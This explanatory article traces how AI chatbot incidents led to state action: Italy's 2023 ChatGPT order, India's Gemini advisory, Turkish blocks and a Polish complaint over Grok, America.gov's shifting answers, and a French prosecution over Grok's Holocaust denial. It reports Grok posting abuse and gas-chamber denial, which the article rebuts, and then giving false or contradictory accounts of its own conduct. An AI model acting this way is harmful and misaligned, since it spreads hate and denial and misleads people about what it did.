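# How Single AI Incidents Lead to Bans, Diplomatic Disputes and New Rules

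## What is an AI incident, and what can a government do about one?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's output or action causes harm, breaks a law or offends the public. Most end with a complaint on social media, a news story or a correction by the developer. In a few cases, a government blocks the system, prosecutes the company that made it, protests to another government or changes the law. An incident escalates when it moves from public complaint to formal action by a state. Cases have accumulated since ChatGPT, a chatbot made by the American company OpenAI, became widely used in late 2022. The triggers have included an insult to a president and a leak of chat titles.

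Official definitions are narrower. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, defines an AI incident in *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to one of four kinds of harm: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of human rights or of the laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. A danger that has not yet done any harm is a "hazard". A chatbot that calls a head of government a fascist fits none of the four very well, unless "communities" is read very broadly. The definition here includes offence because officials have acted on that kind of event.

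*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the laws requiring companies to report incidents are narrower still. The EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems and the general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". California's law, and New York's from 2027, apply to a handful of leading developers and cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control. None of these laws requires anyone to publish the reports, and as of May 2026 no other jurisdiction required AI-specific reports. Officials therefore probably learn about an offensive answer from a screenshot, as everybody else does.

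AI incidents fall into three broad kinds. The first, and the most common in diplomatic disputes, is offensive or false statements, such as when a chatbot insults a politician, denies a historical crime or invents a scandal about a private person. The second is harmful images, especially nudification, which means using AI to make a sexualised or nude image of a real person without consent. Nudification has an identifiable victim, and if the victim is a child, the image is a crime in most countries whatever tool produced it. The third is harmful action by an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by running programs, sending messages and using websites with little supervision. A developer can't undo an agent's break-in to someone else's computers the way it can delete an offensive post.

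### Why a chatbot gives answers that nobody wrote

A chatbot generates its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Its language model uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Nobody at the company writes the answer, and usually nobody there sees it before the user does, but politicians often treat it as a statement by the company.

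The probabilities come first from the training data, a vast body of text in which some words often appear together. In February 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini produced an answer that linked India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, with fascism. Scroll.in's *‘IT Act violation’, says Union minister on Google AI tool’s reply* (2024) reported the software developer Paul Paras's explanation that the more articles on the internet connect the two, the more strongly the model will relate them. Developers then train the model further to be polite and useful, and to refuse some requests.

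The developer also gives a chatbot a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before anything the user writes. These instructions may set a tone, rule out topics or tell the model how to treat news sources. Because they precede every conversation, changing one line can alter millions of answers overnight. The model may also take in new text while it answers, such as search results or, on a social network, earlier posts in the thread. It processes all of this as one continuous text, so a false article, a goading post or the wording of the question can shift the answer.

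Chance also affects which answer a user gets. Suppose that after a loaded question, a model gives a 70% probability to an answer that opens with "Yes" and 30% to one that opens with "No". About three users in ten will get the "No". Because each new word depends on the words before it, the model will usually go on to argue fluently for whichever opening came up. The technology policy expert Pranesh Prakash countered the Indian minister who had accused Gemini of breaking the law by pointing out that this sort of model can give one answer to a question and the opposite answer later. A screenshot proves that an answer was possible, but someone would have to ask the same question many times and count the answers to learn whether it was typical.

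No employee wrote the sentence, but this doesn't fully excuse the developer, because its employees' choices affected how likely the sentence was to appear. The company chose the training data, wrote the system prompt and set how random the model's output should be. It can also add an output filter, which is separate software that checks an answer or image and can block it before the user sees it. Much of the legal argument in these cases is about how responsible this makes the developer.

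### What a state can do

A government that wants to react has roughly seven options, from mildest to strongest:

1. A public rebuke. A minister or regulator criticises the system in a speech or a post. It binds nobody.
2. A request for information. A regulator sends the company written questions, often with a deadline and a penalty for bad answers.
3. A formal notice. The authority names the rule that it thinks the company has broken and gives it time to reply or comply.
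4. An investigation. Officials collect evidence, question staff and may inspect offices or demand access to data.
5. A block. This is an order that stops people in a country from reaching a service, an account or particular posts. The difference matters a good deal: few people notice a block on fifty posts, while a block on a service cuts off every user in the country.
6. A prosecution. The state seeks criminal penalties against the company or the people who run it.
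7. A new law. Parliament changes the rules for every developer, including those that had no part in the incident.

A rebuke on its own is not yet escalation, since nothing formal has happened. The request for information is usually where it starts.

The EU has put much of this sequence into one law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. The European Commission's *El marco de aplicación en virtud de la Ley de Servicios Digitales* describes the procedure. The Commission, the EU's executive, can send a company questions and fine it up to 1% of its yearly worldwide turnover for a false or incomplete reply. It can also demand access to data and algorithms, inspect premises and interview people who agree to talk. If it still suspects a breach, it opens proceedings, and in urgent cases it can order temporary measures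 before it reaches a decision. It must hear the company's side before it finds a breach. It can then fine the company up to 6% of its yearly turnover.

Suspending the service is a last resort, and the Commission cannot do it alone. The breach must persist, cause serious harm and involve crimes that threaten people's lives or safety. Interested parties then get at least fourteen working days to comment. After that, the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base must ask a judge there for the order. This process is deliberately slower than one in which a minister can call the national telecoms authority.

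X, formerly Twitter, has gone through the early stages of this process over its built-in chatbot, Grok. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, the European Commission sent X questions on 19 September 2025 that covered antisemitic posts Grok made in mid-2025. Four months later, the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a formal investigation, by then mainly concerned with sexualised images. Outsiders can seldom see why questions lead to formal proceedings. *The Role of Requests for Information in Governing Digital Platforms* (2025), a study of an earlier DSA case against X, calls the process "substantially opaque" because so few of the legal documents are public.

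Most leading developers are American or Chinese, so a dispute with a company easily becomes a dispute with its home government. The mildest diplomatic step is a letter asking a foreign or supranational regulator to act where the complaining state cannot. In 2025, Poland wrote to the European Commission about Grok's abuse of Polish politicians. A stronger step is for the foreign ministry to summon an ambassador to receive a protest in person. Prosecutors who want evidence from a company abroad normally need help from the authorities in its home state, who can refuse, for instance because they regard the case as an attack on free speech. The home state can go further and threaten sanctions, such as tariffs on the regulating country or travel bans on its officials.

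### The law that officials reach for

Almost all of the laws applied in these cases already existed, and few were written with chatbots in mind. Insult and defamation law protects reputations, and in some countries it gives a president or a national founder more protection than an ordinary citizen. Turkish authorities used it against posts by Grok in 2025. Holocaust denial is a crime in France, Germany and several other European states. Child protection law covers sexual images of minors and, increasingly, what services may show children.

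Platform duties work differently because they concern a company's conduct more than the content of a post. The DSA leaves the definition of illegal content to other EU and national laws, according to the European Commission's questions and answers on the law. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) applies Articles 34 and 35 to the Grok case, where the issue is whether X assessed the risks of its service and did enough to reduce them. A company could break those rules even if its service contained no illegal images, and hosting one would not necessarily break them.

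Data protection law has proved the most adaptable of these options. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for any use of personal data, clear notice to the people concerned, and accurate data. It also applies to companies outside the Union that offer services to people inside it. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used these powers against Clothoff, an app that makes fake nudes. The Garante (2026) describes a provisional order limiting the use of personal data by the company behind the app, which is based in the British Virgin Islands. The grievance was sexual humiliation, but the Garante could act under data protection law because a photograph of a person is personal data.

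That kind of mismatch is common, partly because an authority can use only the powers it has. A privacy regulator, for example, has no mandate over propaganda or the future of work. Jurisdiction also matters, because a law that applies wherever the users are is more useful against a foreign company than one that requires a local office. And some breaches are much easier to prove than others. Anyone can check whether a website has a privacy notice, but showing that a system with randomly varying answers tends to defame people requires asking it many questions. The remedy then addresses the legal ground for the case and may leave the original complaint largely unresolved.

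### Italy and ChatGPT, 2023

On 20 March 2023, a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI closed access from the country. Formally, the order limited the use of data, but it had the effect of blocking the service.

The alarm of those weeks went far beyond privacy. YouTG, a Sardinian news site, grouped the order with warnings from the European Commission, Europol and a large group of scientists and entrepreneurs, most prominently Elon Musk, and described systems that seemed ever better at emulating human behaviour. The Garante gave different reasons in its own statement, in Otto Schmidt's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA* (2023). It said that OpenAI had not notified the people whose data it collected and appeared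 to have no legal basis for collecting that data on a massive scale to train the model. It also said that ChatGPT produced inaccurate information about people and did not check users' ages.

The Garante also did not try a milder measure first. Its president signed the order alone, citing urgency, and the other members ratified it on 8 April. Writing on the mailing list of the Turin research centre Nexa, Carlo Blengino (2023) objected that the president never explained the urgency in the order.

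Talks began within a week. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists nine measures. The authority promised to suspend its order once OpenAI had carried out the first seven, which were due by 30 April. OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining how it used personal data and show it to users in Italy. It had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead. It had to let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, object to the use of their data. It also had to add an age gate that relied on the age users typed in. The other two measures, a plan for real age verification and an information campaign in the Italian media, were due in May.

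Only one of the nine directly concerned what ChatGPT wrote. People could ask OpenAI to correct false statements about them or, where correction was technically impossible, to erase their data. That fallback implies that a developer cannot edit a fact inside a language model the way an editor corrects a newspaper archive. The Garante lifted the ban on 28 April, as ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reported. Four weeks of lost access had led to specific changes to the service but left the larger fears of that spring unchanged.

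The penalty took far longer. In December 2024 the Garante (2024) announced that, after an inquiry, it had found that OpenAI had failed to notify it of the March breach, had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying a legal basis, and had fallen short on transparency and age checks. The decision, dated 2 November, fined OpenAI €15 million and required a six-month information campaign. OpenAI appealed on ten grounds, and on 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision on the first of them, without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law.

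The ground was that the Garante lacked competence to decide the case. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a base in the EU answers chiefly to the data protection authority of the country where that base is. OpenAI had no EU base when it launched ChatGPT, so every national authority could act. On 15 February 2024, while the Italian case was under way, the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's new Dublin subsidiary as its EU establishment. The Garante argued that it could still rule on breaches that had ended by that date, and it sent Ireland only those it considered to be continuing. The judge held that an authority keeps its competence only if it has reached a final decision by the time the establishment exists. The Garante reached its decision nine months after that.

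Lawyers disagree about whether the Irish authority can pursue the case. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), a note by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, expects it to take up the allegations, so that the file "merely changes hands". *Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the European Law Blog, doubts that it can. It argues that Ireland's power over the case comes from OpenAI's establishment there, which did not exist until after the conduct had ended, so the ruling may have left no authority able to act on the launch of ChatGPT. It adds that a dozen European authorities are investigating DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot company with no EU base, and that under the Rome court's reasoning DeepSeek could end all those cases by setting up an EU base in time. The commentary has the stronger argument, at least until an Irish decision or the EU's Court of Justice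 proves otherwise, because the Rome judgment never explains where Irish power over the earlier conduct would come from.

This problem affects the emergency order of March 2023 less than it affects the fine. ADVANT Nctm notes that Article 66 of the GDPR still allows any national authority to take provisional measures when people's rights need urgent protection, wherever the company is based. A regulator in Rome may have lost the power to fine a developer based in Dublin but kept a power to interrupt its service.

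## What happens when a chatbot insults a national leader?

The Italian case began with leaked chat titles, but governments have also reacted to what chatbots wrote about national leaders. Officials in India, Turkey and Poland objected to answers from an American company's chatbot, while in the United States the government's own chatbot contradicted the president. The chatbot produced abuse in the ordinary sense only in Turkey and Poland, so "insult" is a loose word for the other cases.

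### India: Gemini and Narendra Modi

In February 2024 an Indian journalist posted screenshots on X of Gemini's answers to whether Modi, Donald Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, were fascists. The answer on Modi was that he had been "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist", the South China Morning Post reported. Gemini gave no clear answer on Trump or Zelensky, according to Deccan Herald (2024). The journalist alleged bias, and the contrast between the answers made the allegation much more persuasive.

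Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister of state for electronics and information technology, responded on 23 February in a post on X that tagged Google and his own ministry. He wrote that these were "direct violations" of Rule 3(1)(b) of India's Information Technology Rules and also broke several provisions of the criminal code, without naming the provisions. Google replied that it had worked quickly to address the issue. Chandrasekhar had made a similar complaint in November 2023, after a user posted an answer in which Bard, Gemini's predecessor, described the pro-government website OpIndia as biased and unreliable.

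Lawyers doubted that the rule applied. The rule covers "intermediaries", companies such as social networks that carry other people's content and have limited liability for it. In Scroll.in's *What do a minister's threats against Google's chatbot mean for AI*, the technology lawyer Nikhil Narendran argued that a chatbot isn't passing on a third party's information, because it learns from millions of opinions and composes its own response. Prateek Waghre of the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, added that the rules don't mention bias.

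Narendran's argument probably defeats the charge, but it could expose Google to liability as a publisher. If Gemini's answers aren't third-party content, they may be Google's own. Nikhil Pahwa, founder of the technology news site Medianama, argued that the conversation was private and that whoever posted the screenshot made it public. That defense works for a single chat, but less well for a service that may give a similar answer to anyone who asks.

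The ministry left that point open and, in an advisory of 1 March, told platforms across the industry to get explicit government permission before offering untested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. It suggested a pop-up to warn users that the output could be wrong. It also told platforms to label possible deepfakes and misinformation so that others could trace the source, and to ensure their systems did not permit bias, discrimination or threats to the electoral process. Platforms were to report on their compliance within 15 days. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that such advisories are not binding rules under Indian law, although the ministry warned of criminal penalties in this one.

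It is hard to tell how much of the advisory came from Gemini's answer about Modi. The Internet Governance Project, a research group on internet policy, links the two and points to the national election due in the coming months. But the advisory also continued one from December 2023 about deepfakes, and the labelling demands fit that earlier concern better. Gemini's answer probably explains the advisory's timing and language on bias more than the rest of it.

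The permission requirement lasted two weeks. According to Nachiappan's *India's Nimble AI Approach*, startups warned that it could kill their businesses and favour large companies that could afford the paperwork. Chandrasekhar tried to calm them by posting on X that the advisory applied only to large platforms, but the advisory's text made no such distinction. The ministry also did not define "untested" or "Indian Internet". On 15 March it replaced the advisory with a new one, "presumably due to industry concerns", according to a note by the law firm AZB & Partners, *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024).

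The new version dropped the requirements to get permission and submit a report. It kept the labels for unreliable models and the ban on threatening elections, and extended the threat of prosecution to users. Nachiappan sees the reversal as a sign of an agile government. A less flattering explanation is that the ministry had no procedure for granting the permission it had required, since nobody knew who had to apply or what an application would involve.

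India now has binding rules on AI content, but they deal with a different problem. On 10 February 2026 the ministry amended the Information Technology Rules to require labels and markers of origin on "synthetically generated information", as Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* describes. Since 20 February, platforms have had three hours to remove unlawful content after a notice, down from 36, according to Outlook Business' *Social Media Platforms Get 3 Hours to Remove Unlawful, AI Content*. That deadline applies to all unlawful material, whether or not AI produced it.

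Remfry & Sagar's *INDIA* (2026), another law firm's note, describes the amended rules as a framework for synthetic audio-visual content, so a typed answer about a prime minister would probably need no label. The legal site Bar and Bench reports that "information" used for unlawful acts now includes synthetic material. This makes it clearer that a social network must deal with AI content its users post, but it doesn't obviously settle the 2024 dispute over whether a chatbot's developer is an intermediary.

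### Turkey: about fifty posts

Gemini's answer appeared in a private window. Grok, developed by Elon Musk's company xAI, can also reply publicly on X when a user tags the @grok account. In early July 2025, shortly after Musk announced an update, Grok began posting abuse in several languages. xAI said it was removing the posts and had acted to stop hate speech.

The Turkish posts insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdogan, his late mother, the Prophet Muhammad and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the republic. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* describes the prompts only as "certain questions in Turkish", so it is hard to judge how hard users tried to elicit the insults.

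The Ankara chief prosecutor's office opened an investigation and asked a criminal court for an access ban. On 9 July the court, Ankara's 7th Criminal Judgeship of Peace, granted the ban and sent the order to the BTK, the national telecoms authority. The authorities relied on laws that make such insults punishable by up to four years in prison. It isn't obvious whom a prosecutor could charge under such a law when no person wrote the words.

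Some news outlets mistakenly reported that Turkey had banned Grok. The Independent's *Turkish court orders ban on Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok* (2025), for example, described a ban on access to it from Turkey. The mistake was easy to make because the prosecutors had announced an "access ban" without saying what it covered. Buyuk (2025), in *Turkish Court Orders Block On X's Grok For Insulting Leaders*, quoted their statement and expected the BTK to block Grok. But Buyuk found the chatbot still accessible and wondered how anyone could block something so deeply built into X.

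The order covered about 50 posts, according to Yaman Akdeniz, a cyber law expert at Istanbul Bilgi University. The transport and infrastructure minister, Abdulkadir Uraloğlu, confirmed that there was no total ban but said Turkey would impose one if necessary. *Grok's X account has been blocked in Turkey* (Sultanli, 2025) reports that X deleted some of the posts and hid the others from users in Turkey. Turkish users could still ask Grok questions.

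A block like this works better on a newspaper article than on a chatbot. It hides existing answers but does not change the model that produced them, so a user can ask the same question again and get a new answer that no order covers. Only xAI could change what Grok wrote about Erdogan after 9 July.

In September 2025 the Freedom of Expression Association, a Turkish group that tracks online censorship, reported that a court had issued a second, broader order to block the whole @grok account. According to the news site Bianet, the court relied on Article 8/A of Law No. 5651, which allows restrictions to protect national security and public order, rather than on insult. If X had complied, people in Turkey would have seen none of Grok's replies on X, but they could still have used Grok's own app and website.

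X did not comply with the court order to block Grok's account, which was still accessible on 12 September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye blocks access to Grok's X account over national security concerns*. Nearly a year later the order still had no effect, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds*. The court had also sent the order to internet providers, but X encrypts its traffic, so they can't block one account without blocking the entire site. Without X's help, the state could enforce the order only by blocking X for everyone.

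Meanwhile the courts went on blocking single posts. Expression Interrupted, a press freedom monitor, found at least 12 others by Grok that courts had blocked on security grounds between February 2025 and August 2026. None of the four cases concerned vulgar abuse of the president:

- In February 2025, a court blocked four posts on claims that a deputy minister's relative got a civil service job without the required exam.
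- In December 2025, a court blocked three on alleged stock market manipulation involving another deputy minister.
- In March 2026, a court blocked three on an appointment at a university named after Erdogan.
- In August 2026, a court blocked two on fake diplomas and a university linked to the wife of a lawmaker from a party allied with the government.

A Turkish court blocked posts by Grok in February, five months before the July order that Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* and many others treated as the first of its kind. Few people noticed, probably because nothing about the posts was shocking. According to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Grok-generated posts along with 177 news reports blocked by Turkish court*, the posts by Grok in the stock market case were a small part of an order against 177 news reports and social media posts, including some by an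 opposition lawmaker. The judge seems to have treated Grok as one more outlet that repeated an unwelcome story.

### Poland: a complaint to Brussels

The same update led Grok to publish many obscene posts about Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk. In one, which got more than 880,000 views before its deletion, Grok called him a traitor who had sold Poland to Germany and the EU. The news site Notes from Poland points out that Law and Justice, the main opposition party, regularly accuses Tusk of serving German interests. Grok also insulted Mateusz Morawiecki, a former prime minister from that party.

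Some users had invited offensive replies. The best-known post about Tusk's private life responded to a request to describe a crisis in his marriage in the style of a gangster film, and it included crude abuse of his wife. A human comedian might defend such a text as parody, and the user had chosen the genre. But X and xAI, not the user, had decided to let a system with an audience of millions publish it under its own name.

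Krzysztof Gawkowski, Poland's deputy prime minister and minister of digital affairs, announced on the radio on 9 July that the country would report the matter to the European Commission, which could investigate and possibly fine X. "Freedom of speech belongs to humans, not to artificial intelligence," he said, as Wlodarczak-Semczuk reported in *Poland to report Musk's chatbot Grok to EU for offensive comments*.

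On the same day, he wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, asking her to open an investigation under the Digital Services Act and take "all necessary measures" against further abuses. Grok had also posted antisemitic conspiracy theories that week, and *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts* (Stieffatre) presents the letter as a response to those posts. *X's Grok chatbot faces call from Poland for EU probe* (Tar, 2025) mentions offensive outputs and "systemic risks to fundamental rights".

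The shift from Tusk's honour to systemic risk made legal sense, because the DSA does not protect politicians from rude words. Gawkowski's best argument was that there was good reason to think the harm had come "by design". The update had reportedly included an instruction to Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. If he is right, the misconduct lies in X's decision to run a chatbot with that instruction.

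The Commission responded slowly, and its response moved away from the original complaint. On 10 July a spokesperson confirmed that the Commission had received the letter, would answer it and was in touch with X, according to Euronews' *EU Commission talking to X about Grok's antisemitic comments* (2025). The written questions of 19 September covered the antisemitic posts. On 5 December the Commission fined X €120 million, but for deceptive design, poor transparency about advertising and insufficient data access for researchers, according to IT-Online. Those charges came from an investigation that began in 2023.

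The formal investigation of January 2026 centred on sexualised images. Gawkowski's reaction to the news, in PAP's *Global big techs not exempt from EU digital laws, says Polish minister*, was also about "millions of sexualised images". The insults to Tusk appear to have dropped out of the case. However, Euronews (2026) reported Virkkunen as saying that her officials were also looking at other risks of the chatbot, so the posts of July 2025 may still matter as evidence.

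### United States: a government contradicted by its own chatbot

On 29 September 2026 President Trump launched America.gov, a chatbot that uses about 29,000 government websites to answer questions about federal services. Trump called it "damn good". The White House's National Design Studio built the chatbot, the General Services Administration runs it, and it uses both Gemini and Grok, according to *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026).

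Reporters immediately asked the chatbot about the president's favourite claims. When Associated Press journalists asked about fraud in the 2020 election, it said official sources did not show widespread fraud that changed the outcome. When they asked about Trump running in 2028, it quoted the constitutional limit of two terms. It also attributed recent warming largely to human emissions. Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026) lists more examples collected by Daniel Dale, a fact checker at CNN. The chatbot said, for instance, that grocery prices had not fallen since January 2025 and that official data did not support Trump's figure of $21 trillion in investment.

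While Trump was still speaking at the launch, the Associated Press asked the chatbot about the 2020 election again, and this time it replied that it couldn't answer "political questions". Weissert (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* that the chatbot gave the same reply when asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of a felony. By the next day, Dale had found refusals on many of the topics he had checked.

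The change was inconsistent, though. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the chatbot refused to answer Lotz at about 9:15 on the morning of 30 September. It also refused to answer an editor in New Jersey, but told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won. By the time her article came out that day, Lotz was getting the original answers again. Answers on inflation also varied. Dale reported that the chatbot no longer answered his question about it, but on the same day the news agency AFP got the answer "No" to the claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever, according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

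The cause of the change is not known. Fortune and Raw Story blamed the administration in their headlines, but the Associated Press, whose article ran under Fortune's headline, reported only that the site "began modifying its answers". The White House said that America.gov "will continue to be updated", which fits any explanation. The General Services Administration did not immediately answer questions about the chatbot's guardrails.

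Experts who spoke to Lotz gave several possible causes. Someone may have edited the system prompt. Another possibility, from former federal technology official David Nesting, is that such questions lie at the edge of what the model treats as too political, so chance decides whether it answers or refuses. Gemini and Grok may also have different thresholds for what is too political. America.gov stores some answers and reuses them for up to two hours, which can spread a difference between answers but not cause one.

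The timing and the stock phrases about "political commentary" make it plausible that the chatbot was following some kind of instruction. But that instruction might have been in the system prompt from the start, and a single, permanent change on 29 September would not explain why the old answers came back. An outsider would need the system prompts from both days to tell these possibilities apart.

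Nobody had to file a complaint or cite a law here, and no authority took formal action, so the incident did not escalate as the other three did. The comparison with Turkey is still uncomfortable, because a government that runs its own chatbot can get the same result as a Turkish block by editing a paragraph that outsiders never read. A Turkish block at least leaves a court order and a legal ground that a lawyer can challenge, and a number of posts that a monitoring group can count. It is uncertain whether the government made such an edit in September 2026, but America.gov's design allows it.

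### What governments objected to, and which measures lasted

No government in these cases acted because a chatbot had told a provable falsehood about its leader. Gemini's answer attributed an opinion to "some experts", and Chandrasekhar didn't dispute that such experts exist. Most of the insults to Erdogan and Tusk were crude abuse that made no factual claim. America.gov's answers were accurate and came from the government's own documents. Turkey's later blocks did concern factual allegations, but the courts suppressed them on grounds of national security and public order rather than for being untrue. A developer that made its chatbot perfectly accurate would have avoided very little of this trouble.

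The narrow measures lasted better than the broad ones. X deleted or hid the fifty Turkish posts, and courts kept adding a few more. The order against the whole @grok account had no effect, and India's permission requirement was gone within two weeks. The broad measures probably failed because they would have disrupted companies more. Hiding fifty posts barely affects X, while hiding the account would have removed a main feature of its service from a large market. India's requirement would have burdened local startups as well as Google, and the startups protested loudly.

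The Italian order of 2023 doesn't fit this pattern, since it cut off a whole service and OpenAI obeyed. The Garante gave OpenAI a list of steps it could take to restore the service. As far as anyone has reported, the Turkish court's order against @grok gave X no comparable way to have it lifted. Poland asked for less than the Italian and Turkish orders imposed and let the Commission choose the measure. The Commission then pursued the parts of the case that fell within its powers.

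## What happens when an AI system gets history wrong?

Claims about the past can be checked against an archive, so they should be easier to judge than the chatbots' answers about national leaders, which were mostly opinion or abuse. Governments treated three well-known cases very differently. Grok denied a documented genocide, which is a crime in France, and French prosecutors took up the matter within two days. In the United States, Gemini drew historical figures with the wrong race. That broke no law, but 17 months later a presidential order on the AI that the government may buy mentioned the episode. DeepSeek's chatbot repeated the Chinese government's version of events, but the governments that restricted it did so because of concerns about data and security.

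### France: Grok and the gas chambers

On 17 November 2025, X users were asking Grok about the Holocaust in a thread under a post by a convicted French Holocaust denier. One asked whether the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been built for disinfection. *Elon Musk's Grok goes viral for reviving a long-debunked claim about Auschwitz* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025) reports that Grok replied in French that the plans showed facilities "designed for disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus" and that the traces of cyanide were too small for repeated killings. Grok also claimed that the usual account persisted because of taboo, one-sided education and laws against questioning it. *France investigates Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot over Holocaust denial claims* (Adamson, 2025) reports that Grok's French posts also listed Jewish public figures.

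The argument about cyanide comes largely from the Leuchter Report, a discredited document whose author took samples from the ruins without permission. The manager of the laboratory that tested them later said that the author's method made the results practically meaningless. The disinfection claim can mislead because part of it is true. The SS did use Zyklon B, a cyanide pesticide, to delouse clothing at Auschwitz, but it also used it to murder people in other rooms. The plans of some crematoria show undressing rooms, openings for the poison and lifts for corpses. Paweł Sawicki, a spokesman for the Auschwitz Memorial, also pointed out that an SS inventory of every disinfection room in the camp, dated 30 July 1943, does not include the gas chambers.

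The next day Grok told another user, in German, that the claim was false and had been "immediately deleted and corrected". But the post was still visible on the evening of 19 November, with a million views, according to Justice Info's *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'*. Elsewhere Grok denied ever having made the claim. A chatbot generates an account of its own conduct in the same way as any other answer, so neither statement is evidence of what xAI did.

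#### Why the post may be a crime

French law has punished Holocaust denial since 1990, when parliament added Article 24 bis to the press law of 1881. The article applies to anyone who publicly contests the existence of crimes against humanity as defined in the charter of the Nuremberg tribunal. The crimes must have been committed by a convicted person or by members of an organisation declared criminal. The version that France's constitutional court reviewed in *Décision n° 2015-512 QPC* (2016) set a maximum penalty of a year in prison and a fine of €45,000.

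The court upheld the article, reasoning that denying these crimes is in itself an incitement to racism and antisemitism. It read the law narrowly, as forbidding explicit or implied denial and "outrageous" minimisation but leaving historians free to debate. The European Court of Human Rights had taken a similar view in 2003, when it rejected a complaint by the French writer Roger Garaudy. A report of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, quotes that court's finding that contesting clearly established facts such as the Holocaust is not historical research, because its real aim is to rehabilitate the Nazi regime and accuse the victims of falsifying history.

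Grok's post closely matches the kind of statement the law prohibits, and anyone on X could read it, which makes it a clearer case than an answer in a private chat. As with the insults to Erdogan, it is hard to find a person to charge. The judges' reasoning about Garaudy's aim does not obviously apply to a language model. Prosecutors would have to connect the post to decisions by X, xAI or their managers.

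Two campaign groups that filed a complaint, LDH and SOS Racisme, argued in *Contestation de crime contre l'humanité et négationnisme sur le réseau social X* (2025) that the post was predictable because X had set its algorithms to favour hateful content and had stopped moderating it. That may be true of X's feed, but it doesn't show why Grok gave this answer. A leading question and a thread started by a Holocaust denier may have influenced the answer more. The groups also reported the post to Pharos, the police platform for illegal online content, and to Arcom, the regulator of broadcasting and online platforms.

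#### How Grok joined an older case

The prosecutors already had a case against X, so they did not open a new one for Grok. On 12 January 2025 their cybercrime unit had received two reports, one from a member of parliament and one from a senior official, alleging that X's algorithm was being used for foreign interference. The Paris prosecutor's office (2025) handed the investigation to the gendarmerie, a national police force, on 9 July. The two main offences it named were tampering with the operation of a data processing system and fraudulently extracting data from one.

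That was the day of the Turkish court order and the Polish letter about Grok, and some later accounts treat the French investigation as another reaction to the chatbot. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, for example, trace it to "multiple complaints against Grok". But the prosecutors' announcement did not mention Grok. The member of parliament, Eric Bothorel, had complained about a narrower range of opinions on X and about Musk's personal interventions, according to *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026). X called the investigation politically motivated. It said the authorities had asked for its recommendation algorithm and real-time data on all users' posts, and that it had not complied.

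On 19 November 2025 the prosecutors added the gas chamber posts to this file and said they would analyse how the AI worked. This made practical sense because nobody disputes what Grok wrote, so the useful evidence is inside the company, and investigators were already trying to obtain it. But it also tied a fairly simple complaint about one post to a large, bitterly contested case about political influence. X could answer the denial charge with the argument it was already using against the rest of the case, that the whole investigation was an attack on free speech.

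#### From the search to the investigating judges

On 3 February 2026, investigators searched X's French offices with Europol, the EU's police agency, present. The Paris prosecutor's office (2026) asked Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's chief executive until July 2025, to attend voluntary interviews on 20 April, and summoned employees as witnesses that week. It described its approach as "constructive" and said its goal was to bring X into line with French law. *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation* (Corbet, 2026) reported that the office also announced it was leaving the platform. X called the search "staged" and denied any wrongdoing.

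Musk and Yaccarino did not attend their interviews. Attendance was not mandatory, according to Bernama's *France Opens Judicial Probe Into Musk and X After Interview No-Show* (2026), and prosecutors said the absences would not delay the case. That same day, CP24's *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over allegations of child abuse images* (2026) mentioned a report that US justice officials had refused to help the French.

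On 6 May the prosecutors opened a judicial investigation, which put investigating judges in charge, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). The prosecutors asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies (X Corp, xAI and X.AI Holdings Corp) under formal investigation, the French legal status for suspects against whom there is serious evidence. This step comes before any decision on a trial, so headlines about "charges" make the case sound further along than it is. The judges can summon the suspects to place them under formal investigation or, if they don't come, issue a warrant with the same effect. Musk can therefore delay the step by staying in the United States but can't prevent it.

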